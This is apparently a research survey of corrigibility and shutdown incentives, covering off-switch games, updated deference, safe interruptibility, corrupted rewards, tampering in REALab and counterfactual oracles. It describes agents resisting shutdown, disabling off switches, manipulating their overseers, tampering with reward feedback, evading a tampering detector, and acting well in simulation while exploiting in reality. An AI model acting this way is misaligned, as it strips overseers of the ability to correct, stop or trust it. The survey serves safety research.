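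The assumptions are adapted from those for current-reward agents. The data must be private and uninformative about how the world works. Privacy fails, for example, if a user's ratings are public and attract customers, because the agent might then want high ratings more than honest ones. The reward also must not depend on the data, as it would if the user wanted to end up praising the agent.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that it should gather diamonds, and does so. It would go to the user even in a far corner of the board. If the board also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the direct learner would not update on them. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

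### What the designers have to assume

To learn from the data, the agent needs a prior, P(Θ\*), and a likelihood,

P(D_{t+1} | Θ\*, S_t, A_t),

which gives the probability of each thing the user might say or do if a particular reward function were the intended one. An agent can improve most parts of its world model by making predictions and checking them. It can't check this part. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes Θ\* or the rewards that depend on it, so the designers must specify the likelihood themselves.

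More data doesn't help the agent work out what the user on the board wants, because two accounts of the user predict exactly the same corrections, however long the agent watches. The user could want diamonds and make accurate corrections, or want rocks and get every correction backwards. People find the second account absurd because they already assume a good deal about how wishes lead to actions, and an agent has to get that assumption from something other than the corrections.

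CIRL derives the likelihood from a noisily rational model of the human, who takes each action with a probability that rises with the action's value under the intended reward function. Everitt and colleagues object that this model doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with. Suppose an overseer normally gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and the robot is 70 per cent sure its action is good. An honest "go ahead" should raise its confidence to 98 per cent. But if the robot has frightened the overseer into agreeing to anything, "go ahead" is equally likely whether the action is good or bad, and its confidence should stay at 70 per cent. A likelihood that leaves out the effect of fear gives 98 per cent in both cases, which makes the learning process riggable. The counterfactual approach mostly avoids this problem.

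Even with a sound likelihood, the agent has a strong incentive to seek information. In the first version of the off-switch example, a reliable answer raises the robot's expected total from 1 to 7. Suppose the overseer would rather not be asked, and the robot can get the truth only by badgering them, which it correctly rates as a harm of 2. Badgering still yields an expected total of 7 − 2 = 5, which is more than 1, so the robot does it. A direct learner takes account of such harms because they matter under the intended reward function. But early on, when it has the most to learn, it also knows the least about what people mind. If its prior leaves out people's dislike of interrogation, it will see no harm in it. Claim 4 rules out corrupting the answer, but it doesn't rule out extracting it by force or in a hurry.

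### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their game, which is that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If it had others, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide by itself. In the example, a robot that could learn U in some other way, at a loss of c, would get 7 − c, compared with 7 − 13e for waiting. If the human erred one time in ten (e = 0.1), the robot would prefer to disable the switch whenever c was below 1.3.

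The wiki article *updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three equally likely utility functions is correct. Optimising the correct one yields 10, and optimising either of the others yields 0. The AI also believes that people know which function is correct but would achieve only 6, because they are worse at optimising it. If the AI has to act now, its best guess has an expected value of 10/3, or about 3.3. Letting people shut it down and carry on without it has an expected value of 6. The AI should therefore cooperate with its own shutdown, as designers hoped uncertainty would lead it to do.

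But the AI could also avoid being shut down, watch people until it knows which function is correct, and then optimise that function itself. This is worth 10, minus the value lost by watching. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer, and if it foresees this, it already has reason to resist shutdown.

The article considers several ways to preserve the AI's reason to defer. Designers could try to make the AI believe that it can't learn the correct function by watching people. But the AI had a reason to defer only because it believed that people would pursue the correct function, and if they do, their behaviour reveals it. People's behaviour might be ambiguous because it serves all the remaining candidate functions fairly well, but then the AI could probably do something that would serve all of them better. If no observation could ever distinguish between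 the remaining candidates, the AI would average over them and behave as though it had a single fixed function.

In the example, the AI ends up with the correct function and does more for people than they could have done for themselves. Problems arise if the correct function was never among the three. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it would ask people and defer to them on that question, but nothing they could tell it about colour would make it doubt the goal of making paperclips.

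People would want to shut down an AI that learns its utility function because they think it will be wrong even after it has learned all it can. *Updated deference* describes how hard it is to get the AI to share this belief. If a shutdown attempt is evidence that the AI's conclusions are mistaken, the AI will revise them and trust the revised ones. The same problem arises when people want to change the rule by which the AI learns its utility function. The article suggests, as a research direction rather than a solution, looking for some structured way for an AI to believe that it is flawed. It compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which Death reliably predicts which city you will flee to, so whichever you choose is the wrong one.

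### When a robot should disobey

Astral Codex Ten presents this dispute as one between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the centre that Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley. The off-switch paper and a sequel, both co-written by Russell, give three answers.

The first is that an agent which stops deferring because it has learned what people want is doing nothing wrong. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In their model, a human orders the robot to take an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to comply. They define two quantities:

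- obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order;
- the autonomy advantage is the expected reward of what the robot does, minus the expected reward of what the human ordered.

A robot that always obeys can never do better than the human's orders, so its autonomy advantage (the reward it gains over following orders) is zero. A robot that acts on the correct average of its beliefs about the reward does at least as well as an obedient one at every step. Milli and colleagues prove that this optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. As its estimate of the reward approaches the truth, the robot comes to follow only the orders that are best. A less rational human's orders are noisier evidence about the reward, so the robot learns more slowly, but it eventually gains more by disobeying.

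This answer relies on the robot's model being right. For example, the earlier robot that is 99 per cent sure its action is good might have an overseer who errs 5 per cent of the time. If the 99 per cent is justified, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.4, so overruling the overseer gains about 0.3. If the evidence supports only 70 per cent, acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 6.35, so overruling the overseer loses about 5.35. Designers who thought these were the two possibilities would have to be about 95 per cent sure that the 99 per cent was justified before they wanted the robot to act alone. The robot can't make this calculation for them, because it takes the 99 per cent to be correct.

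The second answer, from a footnote in the off-switch paper, is that even when a robot knows the human's utility function exactly, the human may know something about the world that the robot doesn't, such as that the road ahead has collapsed. U is the value of a particular action, so a robot can be certain of people's values and still be unsure of U. It therefore has a reason to defer even after it has learned everything about people's preferences, but only as long as people are better informed than it is about something that matters.

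Russell's third answer is to choose approximations that err towards obedience. Milli and colleagues examined a robot that ignores any prior and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward parameters that make the human's orders most probable. This robot will follow the human's first order if any robot of the kind they study would. Unlike the optimal robot, it also behaves the same if the designers have misjudged how rational the human is.

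Milli and colleagues also studied robots whose list of things people care about is wrong. Irrelevant features make a robot more obedient than it should be, and missing ones make it less. Suppose a car compares routes by time and cost alone. One route is fast and cheap, another is slow and expensive, and a third is exactly halfway between them on both counts but runs along the coast. A passenger asks for the coastal route because of the view. No weighting of time and cost makes that route better than both of the others, so the car can't make sense of the order and takes a different route. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots a richer model than seems necessary. They also suggest that a robot using the maximum likelihood estimate of a person's preferences should nearly always obey the first order it gets, so if it is inclined to disobey, it should suspect that its model is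 missing a feature.

These are sensible precautions against known kinds of error, but they don't solve the problem of *updated deference*, where the AI's whole space of possible goals is wrong in a way nobody has anticipated.

### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how little it takes to lose the off-switch result. A human's reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth

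2 − 52θ,

which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, and the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1, so this robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ. It is uncertain about θ, and it has the right prior for it. Its uncertainty just doesn't extend to the minus sign.

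The robot has the error and θ is 1 in 5 per cent of cases. If everything goes as well as possible in the others, the expected result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05,

so the human would do better not to use the robot at all. Carey then adds an off switch in several ways, and asks each time whether any strategy gives the human a positive expected result.

| Set-up | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect a positive result? |
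|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Carries on | No |
| The shutdown order overrides the robot | Shuts down | Yes |
| As above, but the robot can avoid the place where the override works | Avoids it | No |
| The robot also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a robot without the error | No |
| Shutting down pays what the robot expects to earn by continuing, and avoiding the override costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
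| The same, but avoiding the override gains a little | Avoids it | No |

In the second set-up, the human can order the safe action and then, if the robot doesn't take it, order the robot to shut down. This earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The last two rows use a simple indifference method, whose success depends on whether the robot gains or loses a trivial amount by dismantling the switch. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss, since the robot might find another use for the switch's parts.

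The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and of Milli don't cover these cases, because they assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ. Carey notes that a wrong prior would do the same damage as a wrong sign. He also tests a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues, in which the robot obeys every order for a trial period and then checks how well its model predicted those orders. If the model did badly, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Suppose the robot's model treats two actions as one, and the human always orders the better of the two. The robot's predictions are correct every time, so it passes the test and from then on performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

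Carey objects to how much must be free of bugs for the off-switch argument to work. The prior, the reward function, the list of actions and the model of the human must all be sound, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where something isn't. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and whose code people can verify. He would pair it with a learning agent that has some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if much else is wrong. He thought it feasible to describe such an agent within CIRL, but he didn't construct one.

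### What each side can see

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent never keeps running when an attentive human would ask it to stop. The agent must be able to work out the hidden variable on which the human's judgement depends, know whatever the human has observed, and control whether it shuts down. The human must never ask for shutdown needlessly. These conditions are jointly sufficient, but a deployed system could easily fail to meet any one of them.

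In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber and colleagues studied the case where the human and the agent each have private information. They found that the agent may avoid shutdown under the best joint strategy even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing. For example, a maintenance robot wants to restart a pump. Only the robot can see whether the pump is model A or model B, and only its supervisor knows whether anybody is working on the pump. All the possibilities are equally likely.

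| | Nobody is working on the pump | Somebody is working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +10 |
| Model B | +10 | −20 |

If the robot always waits for permission, a supervisor who knows that somebody is at work expects (10 − 20)/2 = −5 from the restart and forbids it. The supervisor allows it otherwise, so this policy is worth 5. If the robot restarts model A without asking and waits only with model B, the supervisor can infer the model from the robot's waiting, and the value rises to 7.5. Bypassing the supervisor in this way benefits the supervisor, and both would choose this arrangement in advance.

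Here the robot could avoid the problem by naming the model. Garber and colleagues confirm that more communication never lowers the expected result under the best joint strategy. But a limited communication channel can make the agent defer less often than it would with no channel, so designers can't assume that better communication always makes the agent easier to switch off.

Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) questions the decision theory and gives two reasons why an agent might not defer: it might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The first reason has little force if the overseer is perfect, because waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives in every case, and almost any decision rule would recommend it. If the overseer is fallible, waiting is better only on average, and not every agent ranks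 its options by their averages. An agent that looked only at the worst case would compare −20 for waiting with 0 for switching itself off, and would never start work. Neth's second reason is close to Carey's. Pressing a switch reveals what somebody decided, and the agent must then infer what they want using a likelihood that the designers had to assume.

A more radical response is to stop trading obedience against the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets up an assistance game in which every act has a separate shutdown variable, and the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. The shutdown command works as an emergency stop, whose utility doesn't depend on the task. A utility scale is non-Archimedean if some goods outrank others so completely that no amount of the lesser good makes up for losing the greater. If obeying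 the stop command outranked the task in this way, the table of error rates would no longer apply, because a robot 99.9 per cent sure of its action would have no more reason to overrule the overseer than one 70 per cent sure. But the robot would then defer because of the ranking its designers imposed, rather than because it was uncertain about the reward.

### Agents whose goals are settled

All of these results assume an agent that expects to gain something from being corrected. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that doesn't. He calls an agent settled if it sees no value in human intervention, either as information about its goal or as a way of catching its mistakes. Such an agent has the usual incentive to make intervention less likely if it can easily do so. In the off-switch example, it is sure that the action is worth 10, so waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), and every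 error is a loss to it.

Clark accepts that the sign reverses for a suitably uncertain agent with a reasonably rational overseer, and treats this as the strongest reply to his argument. By his definition, an agent can also be certain of its goal without being settled. If it expects to make mistakes in pursuing that goal, and expects its overseers to catch them, it has reason to keep its overseers. Similarly, a surgeon may have no doubt that the patient should live and still want a colleague to count the sponges.

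The most original part of the paper concerns settled agents that want people to do well. Such an agent wouldn't remove humanity, since that would defeat its purpose, but it might manipulate the few people who can override it. Clark guesses that about 20,000 people at AI companies and regulators hold this power, out of 8.1 billion. If the agent's goal is the sum of everybody's welfare, manipulation that destroyed all of these people's welfare would lower the total by only about 2.5 parts in a million. The agent would gain by manipulating them whenever that recovered a larger share of its goal. This result assumes that the goal weights everybody's welfare equally, counts the loss of autonomy only for the overseers themselves, and treats what the agent can achieve as equal to everyone's welfare combined. The argument wouldn't apply to a goal that ruled out manipulation or valued everybody's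 say in how AI systems govern them.

Clark also tested whether current AI systems can work out the basic incentive for themselves. He gave eight frontier models an abstract description of a settled agent subject to a human override, without any of the paper's vocabulary, and asked what followed. Six of the eight concluded, in most of their answers, that the override lowers the agent's expected success whatever its goal, and that the agent has reason to reduce the override's likelihood or impact. The test was small, with about ten answers per model, and a single AI model scored them without blinding. The results show that the reasoning is easy to find from those premises, but not that any of these systems is settled, which Clark doesn't claim. The paper is a single-author preprint. Clark revised it with the help of panels of AI models, which he says is no substitute for peer review.

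Clark argues that intelligence alone would not make an agent uncertain about its goal. Even if the agent knew that fallible people had chosen the goal, knowing what they meant would affect its decisions only if they had defined the goal as whatever they meant. Clark adds that even an agent built this way has a stronger reason to accept being switched off than to accept a new definition of what it is trying to learn, because a new definition would replace the one thing it was never uncertain about.

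## What the agent learns from interrupted, corrected or tampered data

An agent that plans with a model of the world can predict how much reward it would lose by being corrected. Many reinforcement learners have no such model and instead estimate the value of each action from a training record of past states, actions and rewards, which includes the results of any intervention by a supervisor. Whether such an agent learns to avoid supervisors depends on what the record contains about those interventions and how the learning algorithm uses it.

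Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets nothing for the trip. Trips outside therefore bring an average of 0.5, less than sorting does, and the robot learns to stay inside. The reward function is correct, but the interruptions have changed the task the robot is learning. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, includes in corrigibility the requirement that an agent people interrupt must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

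### Two ways to learn from the same record

Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and continues from there. The agent takes a, receives the reward r, arrives in state s′ and takes action a′. Two common algorithms update the estimate as follows:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max_b Q(s′, b)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′)]

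The learning rate α determines how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning uses the value of the best action b available in s′, whatever the agent does there. It is therefore an off-policy algorithm and can learn the value of the best policy while the agent follows another. Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm. It uses the value of the action that came next, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour.

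In a hypothetical example, a robot at a junction can take one of two routes. The direct route leads to a square one step before its goal, where "go" gives a reward of 1 and "wait" ends the episode with 0. A supervisor changes "go" to "wait" half the time. The other route is a detour that disables the supervisor and gives a total reward of 0.8. Rewards are not discounted.

If the record stores the action the robot executed, each intervention appears as "wait", with a reward of 0. Every "go" in the record earned 1, so Q-learning and Sarsa both assign "go" a value of 1. For the step before, Q-learning assigns the direct route a value of 1, because it uses the value of the best action on the last square. Sarsa assigns it 0.5, because it averages over the actions that came next, and half of those were "wait".

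| Algorithm | Action stored in the record | Value of "go" | Value of the direct route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | 1 | 1 | Direct route |
| Sarsa | Executed | 1 | 0.5 | Detour |
| Q-learning | Intended | 0.5 | 0.5 | Detour |
| Sarsa | Intended | 0.5 | 0.5 | Detour |

If the record stores the intended action instead, "go" earns 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The supervisor's interruptions now look like random failures on the last square, so Q-learning also takes the detour. Whether Q-learning disables the supervisor therefore depends on which action the programmer chooses to log.

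When the record contains the executed actions, the Q-learning robot estimates the value of the direct route at 1, but the route yields only 0.5 on average. Like a TI-ignoring agent, the robot does not interfere with the supervisor because it does not account for what the supervisor will do.

### Deleting the interrupted episodes

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows how deleting every episode in which somebody interrupted the agent can bias what it learns. If we ignore discounting, the agent can choose a safe action worth 1/2 or a risky one, which yields 2/3 when it goes well but only 1/3 on average. If people interrupt every time the risky action goes badly and the designers delete those episodes, only its good outcomes remain in the data. The agent then values the risky action at 2/3 and chooses it, which also leads to more interruptions.

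The same thing happens if people interrupt a delivery robot mostly in icy weather. Say the robot works for 100 days, 20 of them icy, and its supervisors interrupt it on 15 icy days and 5 dry ones. Deleting those 20 interrupted days leaves 80, 5 of them icy, so the robot estimates that ice occurs on about 6 per cent of days instead of 20 per cent. A short cut over a bridge is worth 10 when dry and −20 when icy, and the robot can't tell which it is until it gets there. The short cut's true average is 4, but the robot estimates it at about 8 and prefers it to a main road worth 6.

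The bias can persist even if people leave a few of the bad episodes uninterrupted. Designers could reweight the remaining episodes to make up for the missing ones, but according to the post, this has problems too.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong keep all the episodes and treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. Their scheme has three parts:

- a rule I(h), which gives the probability of a call for an interruption after the history h, for instance because an operator has sent a signal;
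- an interruption policy π_INT, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff;
- a number θ_t between 0 and 1, the probability that a call at time t takes effect.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the agent takes action a with probability

θ_t × I(h) × π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t × I(h)) × π(a | h).

The policy π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π_INT, some sequence θ_t that approaches 1 makes the following difference shrink to zero:

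(value of the best policy without interruptions) − (value of π without interruptions).

Both values start from the history that the interrupted agent has produced. In the strong version of the definition, the difference between them goes to zero, and in the weak version its average over time does. However often people have interrupted the agent, it should eventually act as well as possible on the assumption that they will never interrupt it again. Yudkowsky paraphrases the approach roughly as updating the agent after an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

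The calls must sometimes have no effect, so that the agent can still explore. If the supervisor at the last square always turned "go" into "wait", the record would never contain "go", and Q-learning couldn't estimate its value.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
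- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rates for each state and action add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, while its ordinary policy comes to choose only the actions it values most.

One suitable schedule sets the probability that a call to stop the agent takes effect at θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, no calls take effect on the first visit, 90 per cent take effect on the hundredth, and 99 per cent on the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes the stop button more reliable at the start but slows exploration.

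Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. In Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample, with γ = 0.5, the best policy is worth 2 without interruptions. Once interruptions take effect at least half the time, that policy is worth at most 1.75. The agent can get 1.8 by staying in a state where nobody interrupts it, so it stays there and remains 0.2 short of the best uninterrupted value. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this by updating with an action a′ drawn from the agent's ordinary policy instead of the one the interruption imposed. The robot at the junction would then draw "go" and value the direct route at 1.

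Orseau and Armstrong also answer the claim that a superintelligent agent would inevitably resist shutdown. They take an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and show that it can be made safely interruptible in the weak sense. No computer could run this agent. Under their schedule, θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), about 7 per cent of interruption calls would still have no effect after a million steps.

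These guarantees are asymptotic, so an agent that has met only a hundred interruptions may still avoid them. The first condition also rules out a stop button that stays broken once the agent has broken it, because the agent has to break the button repeatedly to learn the value of doing so, and somebody has to repair it each time.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether designers can easily make every algorithm safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a good policy. They also note that if people switch an agent off every night at 2 a.m., it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no interruptions won't. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the framework to several agents that people can interrupt independently. These interruptions can change the joint policy the agents learn.

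### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference between algorithms to whether they are off-policy or on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this distinction doesn't predict the outcome. Their model, the modified-action MDP, adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s),

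the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can represent a supervisor, a damaged motor or a safety filter. It depends on the whole policy, so it can also represent an overseer who inspects how the agent would act elsewhere before letting it proceed.

Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms:

- Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing modified the agent's actions.
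- Virtual Sarsa, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy, converges to the same policy although it is on-policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the executed a′. If it converges, it takes account of later modifications but ignores any modification of its present action.
- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most, so they take every modification into account.

"How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which an agent may try to avoid having its actions modified. It may steer towards states where its actions are less restricted, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it may adopt a policy that doesn't trigger the modification. Empirical Sarsa has an incentive to do only the first, while evolution strategies have an incentive to do both.

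In one experiment, an overseer has an imperfect simulator. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses this choice 10 per cent of the time. In simulation, the agent gets a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality, these rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the overseer simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and each algorithm reached the same policy in all its runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

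| Algorithm | Preferred setting | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest agent that always completed the task in reality would earn an average reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality, which Langlois and Everitt call a kind of treacherous turn. They consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because these agents get caught, which reveals the flaw to the overseer.

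Langlois and Everitt also used simplified versions of two gridworlds, training each algorithm 15 times for a hundred million steps. In one, the agent could disable an off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky on the way to its goal, which gave a small reward but made most of its later actions random. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies did the opposite. Individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies in the off-switch task, probably because of its fixed learning rate.

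An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores harmful ones, so this choice resembles the choice between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents. But designers can record a supervisor's changes differently from harmful ones. If the record stores the executed action when a supervisor intervenes and the intended action when the agent is drunk, Q-learning should leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky. This works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it doesn't work for the simulating overseer, whose decision depends on the policy in another state.

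### Rewards that may be false

The record may also contain false rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this with a corrupt-reward MDP, in which a function C_s turns the intended reward in each state into the observed one:

observed reward = C_s(intended reward).

In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the intended reward is.

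Without further assumptions, the robot can't learn to avoid the shower. For every intended reward function R with values between 0 and 1, the opposite function 1 − R produces the same observations if the corruption is mirrored to match. The robot therefore can't tell whether the shower reading is false or the shower is good and the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows the environment, is at least half that of the worst policy.

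Treating the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward doesn't solve the problem of corrupt rewards. Even if the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, its average loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n in some simple environments with n doubtful states, or 0.99 when n is 100. The agent settles on the state that looks best given its evidence, and that state may be corrupt.

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it gets no evidence from other states against a reading that is too high. Suppose a robot knows that its sensor fails in at most one of two rooms, and that each room's intended reward is 0 or 1. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. From these readings alone, it cannot tell whether the sensor failed in the kitchen, in the shower or in neither. Decoupled feedback helps because the agent can also learn about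 the reward of states it isn't in, which can reveal that a reading is wrong.

| What the robot observes | Intended rewards (kitchen, shower) that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Each room's reward, only from inside that room | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms' rewards from both rooms, with the same readings | (0, 1) |

If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the intended reward of every state as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. In the second case, most of the readings are right because at most q can be wrong. Human evaluations that the agent receives in the laboratory could meet the first condition, and stories about many kinds of situation could meet the second.

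Everitt and colleagues consider cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a borderline case because a person's action mostly reveals the value of states near the current one. They give an example in which the agent consistently misreads a person's actions in one state, concludes that the person likes that state, and stays there.

These results assume that the corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. A supervisor who misjudges showers from every room would mislead the robot just as badly. The model also assumes that the agent's actions can't change the corruption function, so it doesn't cover an agent that builds its own delusion box.

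Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent with only its own rewards to learn from should optimise less hard. Their "quantilising" agent explores every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold. They tested it in a gridworld with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With four good tiles, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but an intended reward of 0.01. The quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 averaged an intended reward of 0.77 with four good tiles and 0.05 with one.

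### Asking about one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops decoupled approval for neural networks. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. The supervisor rates the action's overall consequences, so the agent can be myopic and maximise each rating separately.

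For example, a robot can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the next rating it receives. Its supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing the button at 0. An agent that asks for a rating of the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press the button.

Now suppose the robot asks about an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and that it currently presses the button half the time. The button then adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action the robot asks about. "Work" gets 6 on average and "press" gets 5. The difference is still 1, as it would be without the button, so the robot learns to work.

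The corruption cancels out only if it adds the same amount to every rating. If pressing the button raised only the ratings for "press", that action would average 5 and "work" would stay at 1. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't fit their assumption. With arbitrary corruption, as in the corrupt-reward MDP, learning would be impossible.

They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues built it to drop the usual assumption that feedback is secure, and hoped it might serve as a unit test for tampering incentives (*REALab*, 2020). The feedback passes through "registers", pairs of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number. An agent can change the number by pushing or throwing a block.

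In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 that is behind a locked door. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. They averaged the results over two training runs for each method.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
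| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure access to the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from myopic approval. Agents trained with approval alone didn't seek out registers, but they tampered when they came across one while gathering apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

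The detector failed as you would expect from Soares and colleagues' argument against penalties. It worked well on a standard agent that hadn't trained against it, ending 98 per cent of that agent's episodes. But the agent that trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

Uesato and colleagues trained the supervisor in these experiments, a neural network, with access to the true rewards. The network did not check for tampering, which makes the result more convincing, but it estimated long-term consequences better than most people could. The results also depend on details of the algorithm. When the researchers left out a correction for how often the Q-learning agent requested feedback on each action, tampering rose from 12 to 19 per cent with the same feedback.

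### Learning only from answers that nobody reads

An AI system that only answers questions, often called an oracle, can influence its own training data through its answers. If it predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy shares and make the prediction come true. The counterfactual oracle in Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoids this by learning only from answers that nobody reads.

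With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the answer. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of 0, and people read the answer only after its episode has ended. If o is the answer, F the quantity it predicts, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

−I_E × (F − o)².

The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of F given an erasure. It has no reason to manipulate readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

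Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people did read its answers could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

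The oracle trains only on the few episodes in which its answer is erased before anyone reads it. Because the erasures happen at random, these episodes are a fair sample of what happens when nobody reads the answer. The oracle therefore avoids the bias of the robot that learned ice was rare because people interrupted it in icy weather.

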